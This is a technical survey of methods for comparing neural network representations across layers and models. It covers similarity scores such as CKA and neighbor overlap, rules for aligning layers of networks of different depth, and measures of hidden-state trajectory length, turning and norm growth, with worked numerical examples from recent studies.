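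**Sample-wise cosine** compares an input's state in one layer directly with its state in another. The layers must have equal widths and shared axes, so the method suits layers within one transformer but not separately trained networks. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2025) applied it to a vision transformer after subtracting a global mean, and found that similarity to the last layer followed the same trend as CKA. The paper concludes that the layers hardly rotate the states relative to one another.

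It also proves that similarity rises steadily as layers get closer, assuming the network has learned a kind of shortest path. Observing this pattern is not evidence for the assumption, because the random updates described above also produce it, with a cosine of √((1 + ir²)/(1 + jr²)) between layers i and j for i < j.

### Whether similar states can be exchanged

If layers in two models represent inputs in the same way, one might expect that a state from one model, suitably translated, could replace a state in the other. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tested this in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, using Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, which predict text from left to right, and the encoder of FLAN-T5-base.

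In the first experiment, a small trained network translated middle-layer states from one model to another. A translation counted as correct if the translated state was closest to the target model's own state for the same question. On 20 new questions, translations among the three left-to-right models were correct 45–50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Translations from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 were correct only 5% of the time.

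In the second experiment, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the translated state into the target model as it generated text, and checked whether the text's representation was closest to that of the original question. The control used the state for a different question.

| From → to | Retrieval of the state | Match after insertion | Match in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
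| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | No significant difference |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | No significant difference |

The pairs had comparable similarity scores, so similarity did not predict which exchange would work. This evidence is thin because the successful pair worked in only 7 of 30 trials, which came from ten questions, and its corrected p-value was 0.047. The failures might also be due to the place or method of insertion. The translator was a nonlinear network, so successful retrieval does not show that a rotation would have been enough.

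The study also shows that it is hard to choose a score by its results. Between Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, CKA was 0.013–0.015 in the middle layers, compared with 0.16–0.42 among the three left-to-right models. Neighbor overlap separated the two cases less clearly, at 0.18–0.30 compared with 0.19–0.43. CKA therefore gave the better warning that translation would fail. But untrained copies of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 had a CKA of 0.81–0.82 and a neighbor overlap of only 0.05–0.06, which led Cárdenas Piepereit to prefer neighbor overlap.

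Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA of the trained models to dimensions with extreme values. The high CKA of the untrained models may be due to the small number of inputs, which were 24 pairs of words or concepts. With 48 inputs and hundreds of coordinates, plain CKA is about 0.94 even for independent random vectors. When Kornblith and colleagues compared image networks on a much larger test set, trained networks were much more similar to one another than to untrained ones.

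A claim that states are interchangeable therefore needs its own test. For other claims, the choice of score follows from what each measure ignores.

| Claim about two layers | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| They arrange the inputs alike overall | Linear CKA and Procrustes, with and without extreme coordinates | CKA may reflect only one direction |
| They put distances between inputs in the same order | Rank correlation of distance matrices | Ignores how much the distances differ |
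| They place the same inputs close together | Mutual k-nearest-neighbor overlap | Ignores how groups are arranged; depends on k |
| A linear readout could extract the same information from both | CCA, or regression in both directions | Needs many more inputs than coordinates |
| One network's layers barely change a state | Sample-wise cosine | Needs equal width and shared axes |
| One step along a representation path is longer than another | Angular Procrustes or angular CKA | Raw similarity scores are not distances |
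| A state from one model works in the other | Insert translated states and measure the output | No similarity score can replace the test |

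## Placing layers of different networks on one depth axis

A similarity score compares one layer with another, so comparing whole trajectories also requires a rule for pairing layers. Researchers usually pair layers at the same fraction of depth. This assumes that a deeper network spreads the same computation over more layers. The evidence supports that assumption better for the middle layers of language models than for the first and last layers.

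### Relative depth and its variants

Relative depth is l/L, where l is a layer's number and L is the number of layers. If the embedding counts as layer 0, layer 6 of 12 is at 0.50. Putting layer 1 at depth 0 instead gives (l − 1)/(L − 1), which places the same layer at 5/11, or 0.45. If blocks are numbered from zero, that layer is number 5, and l/L gives 5/12, or 0.42.

The choice of scale affects which layers match. Under l/L, layer 6 of GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers) are both at 0.50. If the scale instead puts layer 1 at 0, they are at 0.45 and 0.48. The first layers of the two networks match on that scale, but are at 0.083 and 0.036 under l/L. A quantity that describes a step between two layers, such as step length, belongs halfway between them, at (l − 0.5)/L. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026)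 counts depth in functional units such as transformer blocks, which helps when software lists the parts of a block separately.

An incorrect layer count also shifts every point on the depth axis. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that the layer that best reveals whether an answer is right lies at 56–70% of depth in five models. For Qwen2.5-7B, it gives this as layer 22 of 32. But Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, list 28 layers for that model, which would put layer 22 at 79%. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, also list 28, but they list 40 for Qwen2.5-14B, where Hu and colleagues list 48. The loaded model is the safest source for L.

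Pairing whole layers requires rounding. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule that multiplies the layer number by the ratio of the two depths and rounds down. If layers are numbered from 1, this pairs layer 5 of GPT-2 Small with layer 11 of Qwen2.5-1.5B (5 × 28/12 = 11.67), but in the other direction it pairs Qwen's layer 11 with GPT-2's layer 4. Rounding to the nearest layer avoids the inconsistency in this example, pairing GPT-2's layer 5 with Qwen's layer 12 in both directions.

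### Interpolating profiles but not hidden states

Depth profiles have one number per layer, so one can interpolate them onto a common grid. To find the value at relative depth u, split uL into a whole number k and a remainder w:

f(u) = (1 − w) f(k) + w f(k+1)

At u = 0.30, GPT-2 Small is at position 3.6, so its value is 40% of layer 3's plus 60% of layer 4's. Qwen2.5-1.5B is at position 8.4, so its value is 60% of layer 8's plus 40% of layer 9's.

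Interpolating to a finer grid makes a smoother plot but adds no information. GPT-2 Small's 13 states interpolated to 101 points are still 13 measurements, so a significance test that treats the 101 points as independent will overstate the evidence. The number of measured layers also limits how precisely one can locate a peak. Usama and Chang found that language models' representations were more alike on problems that most models failed than on problems that most solved. They place the largest gap at layer 18 of 20, but they measured only five evenly spaced layers per model and converted the positions to a 20-layer scale, so the true peak could easily be two layers away on that scale.

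Some profiles also need their values rescaled. If a 24-layer network follows the same path as a 12-layer network in steps half as long, its step-length profile is half as high at every relative depth. Multiplying each profile by its network's number of layers makes the two agree.

Interpolating the hidden states themselves is riskier because it creates vectors that the network never produced. If two states have length 1 and are at right angles, their midpoint has length 0.71, so the path appears to dip toward the origin. Interpolation also changes turning angles. The path (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) has one turn of 90°. Adding the midpoint of each segment gives turns of 0°, 90° and 0°, which average 30°. Interpolating a shallow network's states to match a deeper network would make the shallow network's path look straighter.

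Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the real state halfway through a block, which is h + a, where h is the block's input and a is the attention output. Interpolating between the block's input and output gives a different vector, h + (a + m)/2, where m is the MLP output. It is better to compute lengths, angles or similarities from recorded states and interpolate only the resulting numbers.

### Whether deeper networks stretch a computation or add to it

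Relative depth is the right axis if a deeper network performs the same computation in smaller steps. If it instead adds new steps after those of the shallow network, layers should match by number, and if it adds them before, by distance from the output. A deeper network could also combine these patterns. The theoretical paper *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), for example, studies transformers with fixed layers at both ends and a middle part that repeats more often for longer inputs.

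Suppose a profile peaks at layer 4 in a 12-layer network. Each account predicts a different peak in a 24-layer network.

| Account | Predicted peak |
|---|---|
| The same computation, stretched | Layer 8 |
| New steps after the old ones | Layer 4 |
| New steps before the old ones | Layer 16 |
| Three fixed layers at each end, stretched middle | Layer 6 |

Peaks near either end are less informative. A peak at layer 11 of a 12-layer network would move to layer 22 of a 24-layer network under stretching, or to layer 23 if its distance from the output were fixed, and these two layers are too close to tell apart.

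In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (October 2026), Doshi, Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers on pairs of artificial languages that shared abstract grammar rules but had different vocabularies and low-level rules. The representations of a sentence and its translation were most alike in the middle layers and less alike near the input and output. When they trained transformers of different depths on the same data, this pattern of similarity kept its shape and stretched to span the available layers.

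This comparison is qualitative, but it is good evidence that transformers can stretch a computation over more layers. The setup favors stretching, though, because the algorithm that the transformers appear to approximate gives the best possible prediction in seven steps. Once a network has enough layers to do that, more layers can't improve the prediction. In natural language, more layers may keep improving it.

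**Mapping a shallow model to a deep one.** Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested the question on pretrained models. They reasoned that if a deeper model performed new computation, a shallower model's states would predict it poorly, and the number of predictable layers would be close to the shallower model's depth. They trained a separate linear map from every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B to every layer of Qwen2.5-14B, and measured each map's relative error:

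‖h(14B) − f(h(1.5B))‖ / ‖h(14B)‖

Layers at the same relative depth predicted each other best. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more likely a stretched version of the smaller one than a model that performs entirely new computation.

A large common mean can make the error low for a whole layer of the 14B model, because predicting the mean alone would do well. But it can't explain why one layer of the 1.5B model predicts that layer better than another does, so the diagonal pattern is probably not due to anisotropy. A more serious concern is that the pattern might arise without any shared intermediate steps. If the states in both models gradually change from representing the current token to representing the next one, early layers will match early layers and late layers will match late ones, whatever happens in between.

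Measurements of agreement at different depths make this concern more plausible. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) compared five models and found average agreement of 0.90–0.93 at the embedding, 0.33–0.45 in the middle of the network, and about 0.65 at the final layer. It attributes the high agreement at the embedding to overlapping vocabulary. The models agreed least in the middle, where the stretched and added accounts differ most.

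**Following a landmark across sizes.** Csordás and colleagues also found a change in layer behavior near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. Except for the last few, layers in the second half changed the hidden state less relative to its norm. Skipping a layer in that half had little effect on how the model processed later tokens. Around the same depth, the cosine between a layer's update and the state it is added to changed from mostly negative, which suggests erasing what the state contains, to positive, which suggests strengthening it.

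Hu and colleagues located this change of sign in Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, so their results can be used to test the accounts. In the 1.5B instruction-tuned model, it occurs at layer 17 of 28 (counting from 1) on HellaSwag, a set of questions about everyday situations. The table shows where it should occur in the larger models under each account.

| | 7B (28 layers) | 14B (48 layers) | 32B (64 layers) |
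|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 18 | 28 | 44 |
| Predicted by stretching | 17 | 29 | 39 |
| Predicted by a fixed layer number | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Predicted by a fixed distance from the output | 17 | 37 | 53 |

Stretching gives the closest prediction in both of the deeper models. It is also closest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The landmark there is at layer 21 in both 28-layer models, layer 33 in the 14B model (stretching predicts 36) and layer 47 in the 32B model (stretching predicts 48).

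A landmark closer to the output gives conflicting evidence on whether to stretch the depth axis or match layers by their distance from the output. Hu and colleagues applied the output head to each layer's state and found the first layer whose five most likely tokens overlapped with the final five by more than 0.3. On HellaSwag, this was layer 24 in the 1.5B model, 27 in the 7B model, 46 in the 14B model and 62 in the 32B model. Starting from the 7B model, stretching predicts layers 46 and 62 exactly. Starting from the 1.5B model, which has the same number of layers as the 7B model, stretching predicts 41 and 55, while keeping a fixed distance from the output predicts 44 and 60, which are closer.

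The best matches between layers also give a mixed result. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compared features from two Gemma models, extracted with sparse autoencoders (networks that break hidden states down into many simpler components). The best match was between layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and layer 19 of Gemma-2-9B (42 layers). Layer 19 falls between the layer with the same number, 14, and the layer at the same relative depth, about 23. But the best match scored 0.73, and nearby pairs in the middle of the networks scored 0.64–0.71, so its exact position is weak evidence.

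Overall, stretching explains the middle of these language models better than a fixed layer number does. But the best evidence comes from one model family, and the result may not hold for other architectures. Lange and colleagues' VGG networks, for example, did not line up by relative depth.

### First and last layers

Stretching networks to a common depth axis works less well for their first and last layers than for their middle layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* measured the angle between consecutive hidden states in Pythia models of different depths. The first and last layers turned the state by close to 90° in every model, and only the middle layers' turns shrank as depth increased.

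If the first layer does the same job in every network, relative depth (l/L) misaligns its output. The state after layer 1 is at 0.083 in a 12-layer network and at 0.021 in a 48-layer network, so l/L matches layer 1 of the first network with layer 4 of the second. Multiplying each profile by the network's depth also fails here, because it would bring the middle layers' turns to the same height but make the first layer's turn look four times as large in the 48-layer network as in the 12-layer one.

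One solution is to match first layers to first layers and last layers to last layers, and rescale only the depths between them. In a network of L layers, the state after layer l then has position (l − 1)/(L − 2), which is 0 after the first layer and 1 just before the last. *On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks* (2021) similarly matches the first and last hidden layers directly. Another solution is to report results for the ends separately. *DepthBench* (2026) excludes the first quarter of each network from some of its statistics, because the first few layers are important in almost all architectures and can hide differences among later ones.

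*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* also questions whether the middle layers follow a shared path. The updates of neighboring layers were only weakly correlated, which doesn't fit a smooth path cut into smaller steps. The paper argues that many middle layers do similar work and that their errors partly cancel. If so, relative depth can still distinguish the middle layers from those near the ends, but the difference between relative depths of 0.45 and 0.55 may mean little.

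### Distance traveled

One can measure depth by how far the hidden state has moved instead of by counting layers. The position of layer l is then the sum of the step lengths up to l, divided by the sum over all layers. If the steps have lengths 10, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, the state has covered half of the total distance after layer 1 and 60% after layer 2.

Measuring depth as a fraction of the total angular distance helps align the first and last layers of different networks. Pythia-410M has 24 layers. Its first and last layers each turn the state by about 1.57 radians, and the 22 layers between them by about 0.45 radians each, for a total of about 13.0. The first layer therefore covers about 12% of the distance. In a 12-layer network with the same turns at both ends and middle turns of 0.9 radians each, the total is 12.1 and the first layer covers 13%. The two first layers nearly coincide on this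 axis, whereas under l/L they are at 0.04 and 0.08.

On an axis based on distance travelled, a massive activation that appears in one layer can take up most of the total distance and squeeze all other layers into what remains. Layer positions also depend on the measure of step size, since raw lengths, angles and CKA-based distances give different results. The axis can't be used to compare step lengths, because it defines equal distances as equal amounts of depth and so gives every network's trajectory the same constant speed.

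### Best match by similarity

Another approach is to score the similarity of every pair of layers across the two networks and match each layer with its highest-scoring partner. This requires no assumption about depth, but it matches each layer independently, so several layers can share a partner while others have none. The matches can also change depending on which network one starts from. Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the measured similarity, even for unrelated networks.

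Matching layers by similarity is more reliable when similarity peaks sharply. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) found that similarity between vision models was concentrated along the diagonal of the layer grid, while similarity between language models was high across much of the grid, especially among middle and deep layers. When many layers match almost equally well, a small change in the texts can move the best match by several layers.

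To prevent uneven use of layers, Shah and Khosla (2025) matched all layers at once in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*. Their method divides each layer's weight among the other network's layers, and all layers within a network have the same total weight. Between Llama and Qwen models, independent best matches were noisy, but the balanced matching followed the diagonal, pairing layers at similar relative depths.

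The method doesn't impose the order of the layers, so finding that early layers match early layers is informative. But the balance requirement determines the slope. If every layer has to take an equal share and the order is preserved, the only possible plan matches layers by relative depth. Even if a network's last 12 layers did something new, the method would still have to match them to layers in the other network. It therefore can't test whether deeper networks spread the same computation over more layers or add new computation.

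The scores also depend only weakly on which layers are matched. Between Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, Shah and Khosla's plan reconstructed one model's states from the other's with a correlation of 0.558. Shuffling the layer assignments lowered the correlation only to 0.510, slightly above the 0.505 from matching each layer independently to its best counterpart.

To compare several ways of pairing layers, Sudakov and colleagues measured how well each let them predict one model's states from another's, using 42 pairs formed from seven models. Between models of comparable size, recall at rank 1 (a retrieval score from 0 to 1) was 0.727 when they paired layers by relative depth, 0.716 when they counted back from the output, and 0.544 when they paired by CKA. When they went from larger to smaller models, relative depth and counting back again scored almost the same (0.757 and 0.759), so good predictions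 are weak evidence for either pairing.

The low CKA result may occur because the method averages nearly all layers. It turns each layer's CKA scores into weights with a softmax, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. If the scores range from 0.80 to 0.95 and are not scaled up first, the largest weight is only 1.16 times the smallest.

A map with learned weights scored highest, at 0.833 for models of comparable size. It roughly followed depth order, but it matched each layer to a band of neighboring layers in the other model, and limiting each layer to one counterpart made every retrieval score worse. This could mean that one network spreads over several layers what the other does in one, or that neighboring layers are so similar that averaging them reduces noise.

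### Functional landmarks

A landmark is a layer where something identifiable happens, such as the first layer from which one can predict the answer. Aligning networks at a landmark compares them at the same stage of processing, even if they reach it at different depths.

Usama and Chang used this approach in a study from May 2026. For each of 14 language models, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the hidden state whether the model would answer a problem correctly. They divided each model's layers at the point where the probe first did better than chance. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of 91 model pairs.

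The first layer at which a probe beats chance depends on the amount of data. If chance is 50%, a probe tested on 200 problems has to reach about 57% to be two standard errors above it, while one tested on 800 problems needs only 53.5%. More data tends to move the landmark to an earlier layer. Chance also differs between models. Gemma-1-2B solved 24.5% of the problems, so a classifier that always predicts failure would be right 75.5% of the time, compared with 55% for one that always predicts success for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The landmarks would be easier to compare if they were defined by a fixed margin of accuracy above each model's baseline, measured on the same number of problems.

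Some landmarks fall at similar relative depths. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories about families that ended just before a word such as "daughter". In models from 120 million to 14 billion parameters, the output head began to favor words for family relations at around two-thirds of depth. This shift came earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 model family. In several of the largest models, it came a few layers earlier for easier stories, so a comparison should use the same texts for every model.

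The range of layers searched can make models appear to agree on the relative depth of their best layer. *Correctness Is a Direction* tested no layers shallower than 0.60 of a model's depth, and Llama-3.2-1B's best layer was at that limit. A better layer could lie earlier in that model, and the search could not have found a best layer at 0.30 in any model.

The position of a landmark can also depend on the training data. In Doshi and colleagues' eight-layer transformers, translated sentences were most alike in the second-to-last layer when the training data contained few sentences that mixed both languages, and near the middle when it contained more. Two language models with the same number of layers could therefore have landmarks at different layers if they were trained on different data.

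A single landmark aligns two networks at only one point, so the other depths must be interpolated. If the landmark lies at relative depth 0.5 in one network and 0.7 in another, one can stretch the first network's depth axis before the landmark and compress it after. Depth 0.25 in the first network then corresponds to 0.35 in the second, and 0.75 to 0.85.

### Timing, height and the limits of warping

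Functional data analysis, a branch of statistics that treats whole curves as data, distinguishes two ways curves can differ. They differ in timing (or phase) when the same features appear at different positions, and in height (or amplitude) when their values differ at matching positions. For example, two networks whose profiles peak at depths 0.33 and 0.67 differ in timing. If both profiles peak at 0.33 but one peak is twice as high, they differ in height.

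Consider two six-layer networks with the following profiles.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each network's profile has a single peak of height 3, but the average of the two profiles has two peaks of height 1.5. The profiles differ only in the depth at which they peak, yet their correlation is −0.35, which suggests that they have nothing in common.

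Warping corrects for timing by stretching some parts of the depth axis and compressing others. The standard method is dynamic time warping, which *Dynamic Weight Alignment for Temporal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) describes as a search for the pairing of two sequences with the smallest total distance. It keeps the layers in order but lets one layer pair with several. If d(i, j) is the difference between layer i of one network and layer j of the other, the smallest total up to that pair is

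D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min{D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1)}

For networks A and B, it pairs A's layer 0 with B's layers 0–2, the two peaks with each other, and A's layers 4–6 with B's layer 6. This reduces the total difference between the profiles from 8 to 0.

This perfect agreement shows little more than that both profiles have one peak. Free warping can perfectly align any two smooth profiles that rise to one peak and then fall, provided they have the same heights at the start, the peak and the end. Every height on the way up in one profile also occurs on the way up in the other, and likewise on the way down, so warping can always pair equal heights in the right order. Rescaling each profile to run from 0 to 1 beforehand also removes any difference in peak height.

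An order-preserving warp cannot turn a profile with several peaks into one with a single peak. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found profiles with several peaks in 1.7-billion-parameter models built by adding blocks of layers during training. In these models, the relative size of the updates peaked at the last layer of every block.

A useful warp therefore limits how far layers can shift. The simplest limit forbids pairing layers that are too far apart in relative depth. For networks A and B, the total difference is 8 with no shift, 6 with shifts of up to one layer, and 0 with shifts of up to two layers. Because allowing one more layer of shift can turn a poor match into a perfect one, researchers must choose the limit before they see the result. One way to choose it is to train several copies of the same architecture and measure how far apart their peaks are.

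A penalty is more flexible than a strict limit. Bhattacharya, Kalsariya and Manwani (2026), in *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks*, match layers by CKA, keep the first and last layers fixed, and subtract a penalty whenever the alignment moves forward in only one network:

γ |i/L(A) − j/L(B)|

A larger γ keeps the result closer to relative depth. They applied this to networks of only two or three layers. In deeper networks, adding up similarities as they do could favor needlessly long alignments, because each extra pair of layers adds a positive score. Adding up distances, as dynamic time warping does, avoids this.

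A report of a warped comparison should give the agreement before and after warping, the limit or penalty on the warp, and the largest shift in relative depth, which is 0.33 for networks A and B. Any controls should be warped under the same limit or penalty. It also helps to test the alignment on a measure that wasn't used to find it. If two networks are aligned by CKA and their turning angles also line up, the warp probably reflects a real correspondence between their layers.

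## Measuring length, turning and progress along a trajectory

Once two networks' layers share a depth axis, one can compare how long their paths are, how sharply the paths turn and how steadily they approach their endpoints. All of these measures depend on the number of layers, so they can differ between networks that follow the same curve in steps of different size, or be similar for networks that follow unrelated paths.

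### Four measures of a token's path

A network with L layers moves a token's hidden state in L steps, Δ(l) = h(l+1) − h(l). Four measures describe the result.

| Measure | Formula | Value for a straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | Σ ‖Δ(l)‖ | The end-to-end distance |
| Length ratio | Path length / ‖h(L) − h(0)‖ | 1 |
| Turning angle | Angle between Δ(l) and Δ(l+1) | 0° |
| Adjacent-layer cosine | Cosine of h(l) and h(l+1) | Depends on where the origin lies |

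The turning angle and the adjacent-layer cosine are easy to confuse. The turning angle compares the directions of two consecutive steps, while the cosine compares the directions of two consecutive states from the origin. If a state moves from (10, 0) to (11, 0) and then to (11, 1), the path turns by 90°, but the adjacent-layer cosines are 1 and 0.996. A path far from the origin can turn sharply at every layer and still have cosines near 1.

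### What happens when the number of layers changes

Three artificial paths show how the measures depend on depth. The first is a quarter circle around the origin, cut into equal steps. The second is a random walk that starts at distance 1 from the origin and takes steps of length 1 in independent directions. In the third, every layer replaces the state with an unrelated one of the same length.

| Path | Steps | Average turn | Length ratio | Last adjacent-layer cosine |
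|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter circle | 12 | 7.5° | 1.11 | 0.991 |
| Quarter circle | 48 | 1.9° | 1.11 | 0.9995 |
| Random walk | 12 | 90° | 3.5 | 0.961 |
| Random walk | 48 | 90° | 6.9 | 0.990 |
| Independent points | 12 | 120° | 12 | 0 |
| Independent points | 48 | 120° | 48 | 0 |

Independent directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. By Pythagoras, L such steps of length 1 end about √L from the start, so the length ratio is about L/√L = √L. For independent points, the angle between successive steps is about 120° because x₁ appears with opposite signs in x₁ − x₀ and x₂ − x₁. If the points have length r, the steps' inner product is about −r² and each step has squared length of about 2r², so the cosine of the angle is about −1/2.

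No single correction for depth suits all three paths. Multiplying the average turn by L makes the two quarter circles agree, but makes the longer random walk appear to bend four times as much as the shorter one. It is safer to measure both networks over the same number of steps. Taking every third state of GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and every seventh state of Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers) gives four steps each, with endpoints at the same relative depths. When every fourth state is sampled, the 48-step quarter circle again turns by 7.5° per step, and the longer random walk's ratio falls back to 3.5.

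Longer steps can also reveal a weak common direction. Suppose each layer moves a state 1 unit in a fixed direction and 3 units in a random direction perpendicular to it. The angle between successive steps is then about 84°, which looks nearly random. If seven layers are combined into one step, the fixed part grows to 7 units but the random part grows only to 3√7, or about 7.9, and the angle between steps falls to 64°.

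Width affects angles less than lengths. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in a hidden state of width d has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so random turning angles vary around 90° with a standard deviation of about 2.1° at width 768 and 1.5° at width 1,536. If most of the movement lies along about ten directions, the standard deviation is about 18° at any width. Raw path length grows in proportion to √d when coordinates keep the same typical size, so doubling the width alone multiplies it by about 1.4.

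### Growing states and the weight of late layers

Hidden states usually get longer with depth. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) found that in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, they grow by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, which makes them about 4.9 times as long by layer 41. The outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts grew at about the same rate, although the attention outputs seemed to grow more slowly from around layer 30. If the steps between layers also grow by 4.5% per layer, the second half of that range accounts for 69% of the trajectory's length between layers 5 and 41.

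The post's favored explanation is normalization, which makes it hard for a block to cancel old content exactly but easy to outweigh it by adding something slightly larger. The weights support part of this account. Over layers 30 to 43, the feed-forward parts produced larger outputs with depth even when given random vectors of fixed size, so the growth there is built into the weights. But the pattern has exceptions. Growth was faster than exponential in GPT-2 Small, some models from the research group EleutherAI had stretches where the states shrank, and start markers and padding followed irregular curves.

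More recently, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) studied a larger set of more than 30 language models, with 12 to 80 layers, in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*. For each layer they computed the logarithm of the growth factor, ln(‖h(l)‖/‖h(l−1)‖), then divided its variance across layers by its squared mean. This ratio is 0 when growth is perfectly exponential. Growth was close to exponential in most trained models, while untrained models took steps of roughly equal length. In Pythia 12B, the exponential pattern emerged during training, mainly in layers 5 to 20. They define the last state to include the final normalization, so the last growth factor doesn't measure what the last block did.

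For models of different depth, total growth over the same range of relative depth is a fairer comparison than growth rate per layer. At 4.5% per layer, a state grows 1.7-fold over 12 layers and 8.3-fold over 48.

Growth doesn't determine step length either. If a layer multiplies a state's length by g, and c is the cosine between the old and new states, then

(‖Δ‖/‖h‖)² = 1 + g² − 2gc

With g = 1.045, a step along the state is 4.5% of the state's length, while a perpendicular step is 30%. Two networks with identical growth can therefore differ nearly sevenfold in path length. The formula also means that any two of step length, growth and adjacent-layer cosine determine the third, so they are not three independent findings.

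Uneven steps distort the length ratio as well. A random walk of 48 steps that grow by 4.5% each has a ratio of 6.0, compared with 6.9 for equal steps, so it looks straighter. In an extreme case, 12 mutually perpendicular steps, 11 of length 1 and one of length 100, give a path length of 111 and an end-to-end distance of 100.05. The ratio is 1.11, the same as for the quarter circle. A false jump at the final normalization can produce this result. A massive activation that appears and later fades raises the ratio instead, because it adds two very large steps to the length but almost nothing to the end-to-end distance.

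One remedy is to scale every hidden state to length 1 before measuring, which leaves only changes of direction, but this introduces other distortions. For example, the states (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3) are equally spaced on a straight line, but scaling them puts them on an arc with shrinking gaps.

| | Step lengths | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original states | 1, 1, 1 | 0°, 0° |
| Each state scaled to length 1 | 0.77, 0.32, 0.14 | 32°, 13° |

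Scaling the states bends the path and makes its early steps the largest. It also makes the result depend on where the origin is, so a large common mean shrinks every step. Standardizing each layer separately causes the false movement described earlier. Scaling the steps instead of the states keeps late layers from dominating without bending the path.

### How straight trained paths are

Aubry and colleagues do this with the line-shape score, which is the length ratio after every step has been scaled to length 1:

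score = L / ‖Σ Δ(l)/‖Δ(l)‖‖

A straight path has a score of 1. Over 1,200 prompts, the average score was 4.25 for trained models and 6.54 for untrained models. Aubry and colleagues describe this as considerable linearity that emerges with training.

The comparison with untrained models supports the second half of that description better than the first. A random walk over L layers scores √L, which is 3.5 at 12 layers, 5.7 at 32 and 8.9 at 80. A score of 4.25 would therefore mean a path more crooked than a random walk at 12 layers but much straighter than one at 80. When they compare the score with the 2.0–3.0 reported for residual image networks, they acknowledge that depth and width affect it.

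The average cosine c over all pairs of steps, neighboring or not, is less sensitive to depth. It follows from the score S:

c = (L²/S² − L) / (L(L − 1))

For the quarter circle, c is 0.79 with 12 steps and 0.81 with 48, and for a random walk it is 0 at any depth. A score of 4.25 at 32 layers, the most common depth in the study, gives c = 0.025, which means that the steps differ in direction by nearly 89° on average. Even this small cosine has a large effect over many layers, because the squared end-to-end distance of L unit steps is L + L(L − 1)c. At 32 layers, the squared distance is 32 for a random walk, and a c of 0.025 adds about 25.

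This helps explain two findings that seem to conflict. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* reports that updates shrink roughly in proportion to 1/L and that neighboring updates are only weakly correlated. To cover the same distance in 48 steps instead of 12, steps must be a quarter as long if they share a direction, but only half as long if their directions are random. If deep and shallow networks cover similar distances, 1/L shrinkage therefore suggests that the updates are coordinated. A correlation too weak to notice between any two layers may be enough to produce this coordination.

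### Three language models compared

The June 2026 study by Pandey and colleagues measured path length, turning angle and adjacent-layer cosine in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They wrote 150 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens, 30 for each of five types: semantic categories such as animals, small variations in wording, analogies, multi-step reasoning, and ambiguous words. They also used two measures that compare prompts. The convergence index is the average distance from a category's prompts to prompts outside it, minus the average distance within the category. Stability is the cosine between the states of a phrase and a slight rewording, such as "cat" and "a cat".

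| | GPT-2 Small | TinyLlama-1.1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 22 | 28 |
| Average turn, reasoning | 45° | 48° | 41° |
| Average turn, rewording | 18° | 17° | 15° |
| Layers with the largest turns | 2–5 | 5–10 | 5–9 |
| The same in relative depth | 0.17–0.42 | 0.23–0.45 | 0.18–0.32 |
| Peak convergence index | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| With shuffled category labels | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

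The convergence result has the most direct control. Shuffling the category labels changes only how the hidden states are grouped, and it reduced the index almost to zero. Prompts about animals therefore end up closer to one another than to other prompts, although this might partly reflect shared words.

Pandey and colleagues interpret the similar turning angles as agreement between the models. But the paths of Qwen's reasoning prompts turn by about 41° per layer, and they should turn by only about 19° if Qwen followed GPT-2's curve in smaller steps. Qwen's path turns by about 1,100° in total over 27 turns, compared with about 490° over 11 turns for GPT-2. These figures fit poorly with the idea that a deeper network spreads the same path over more layers.

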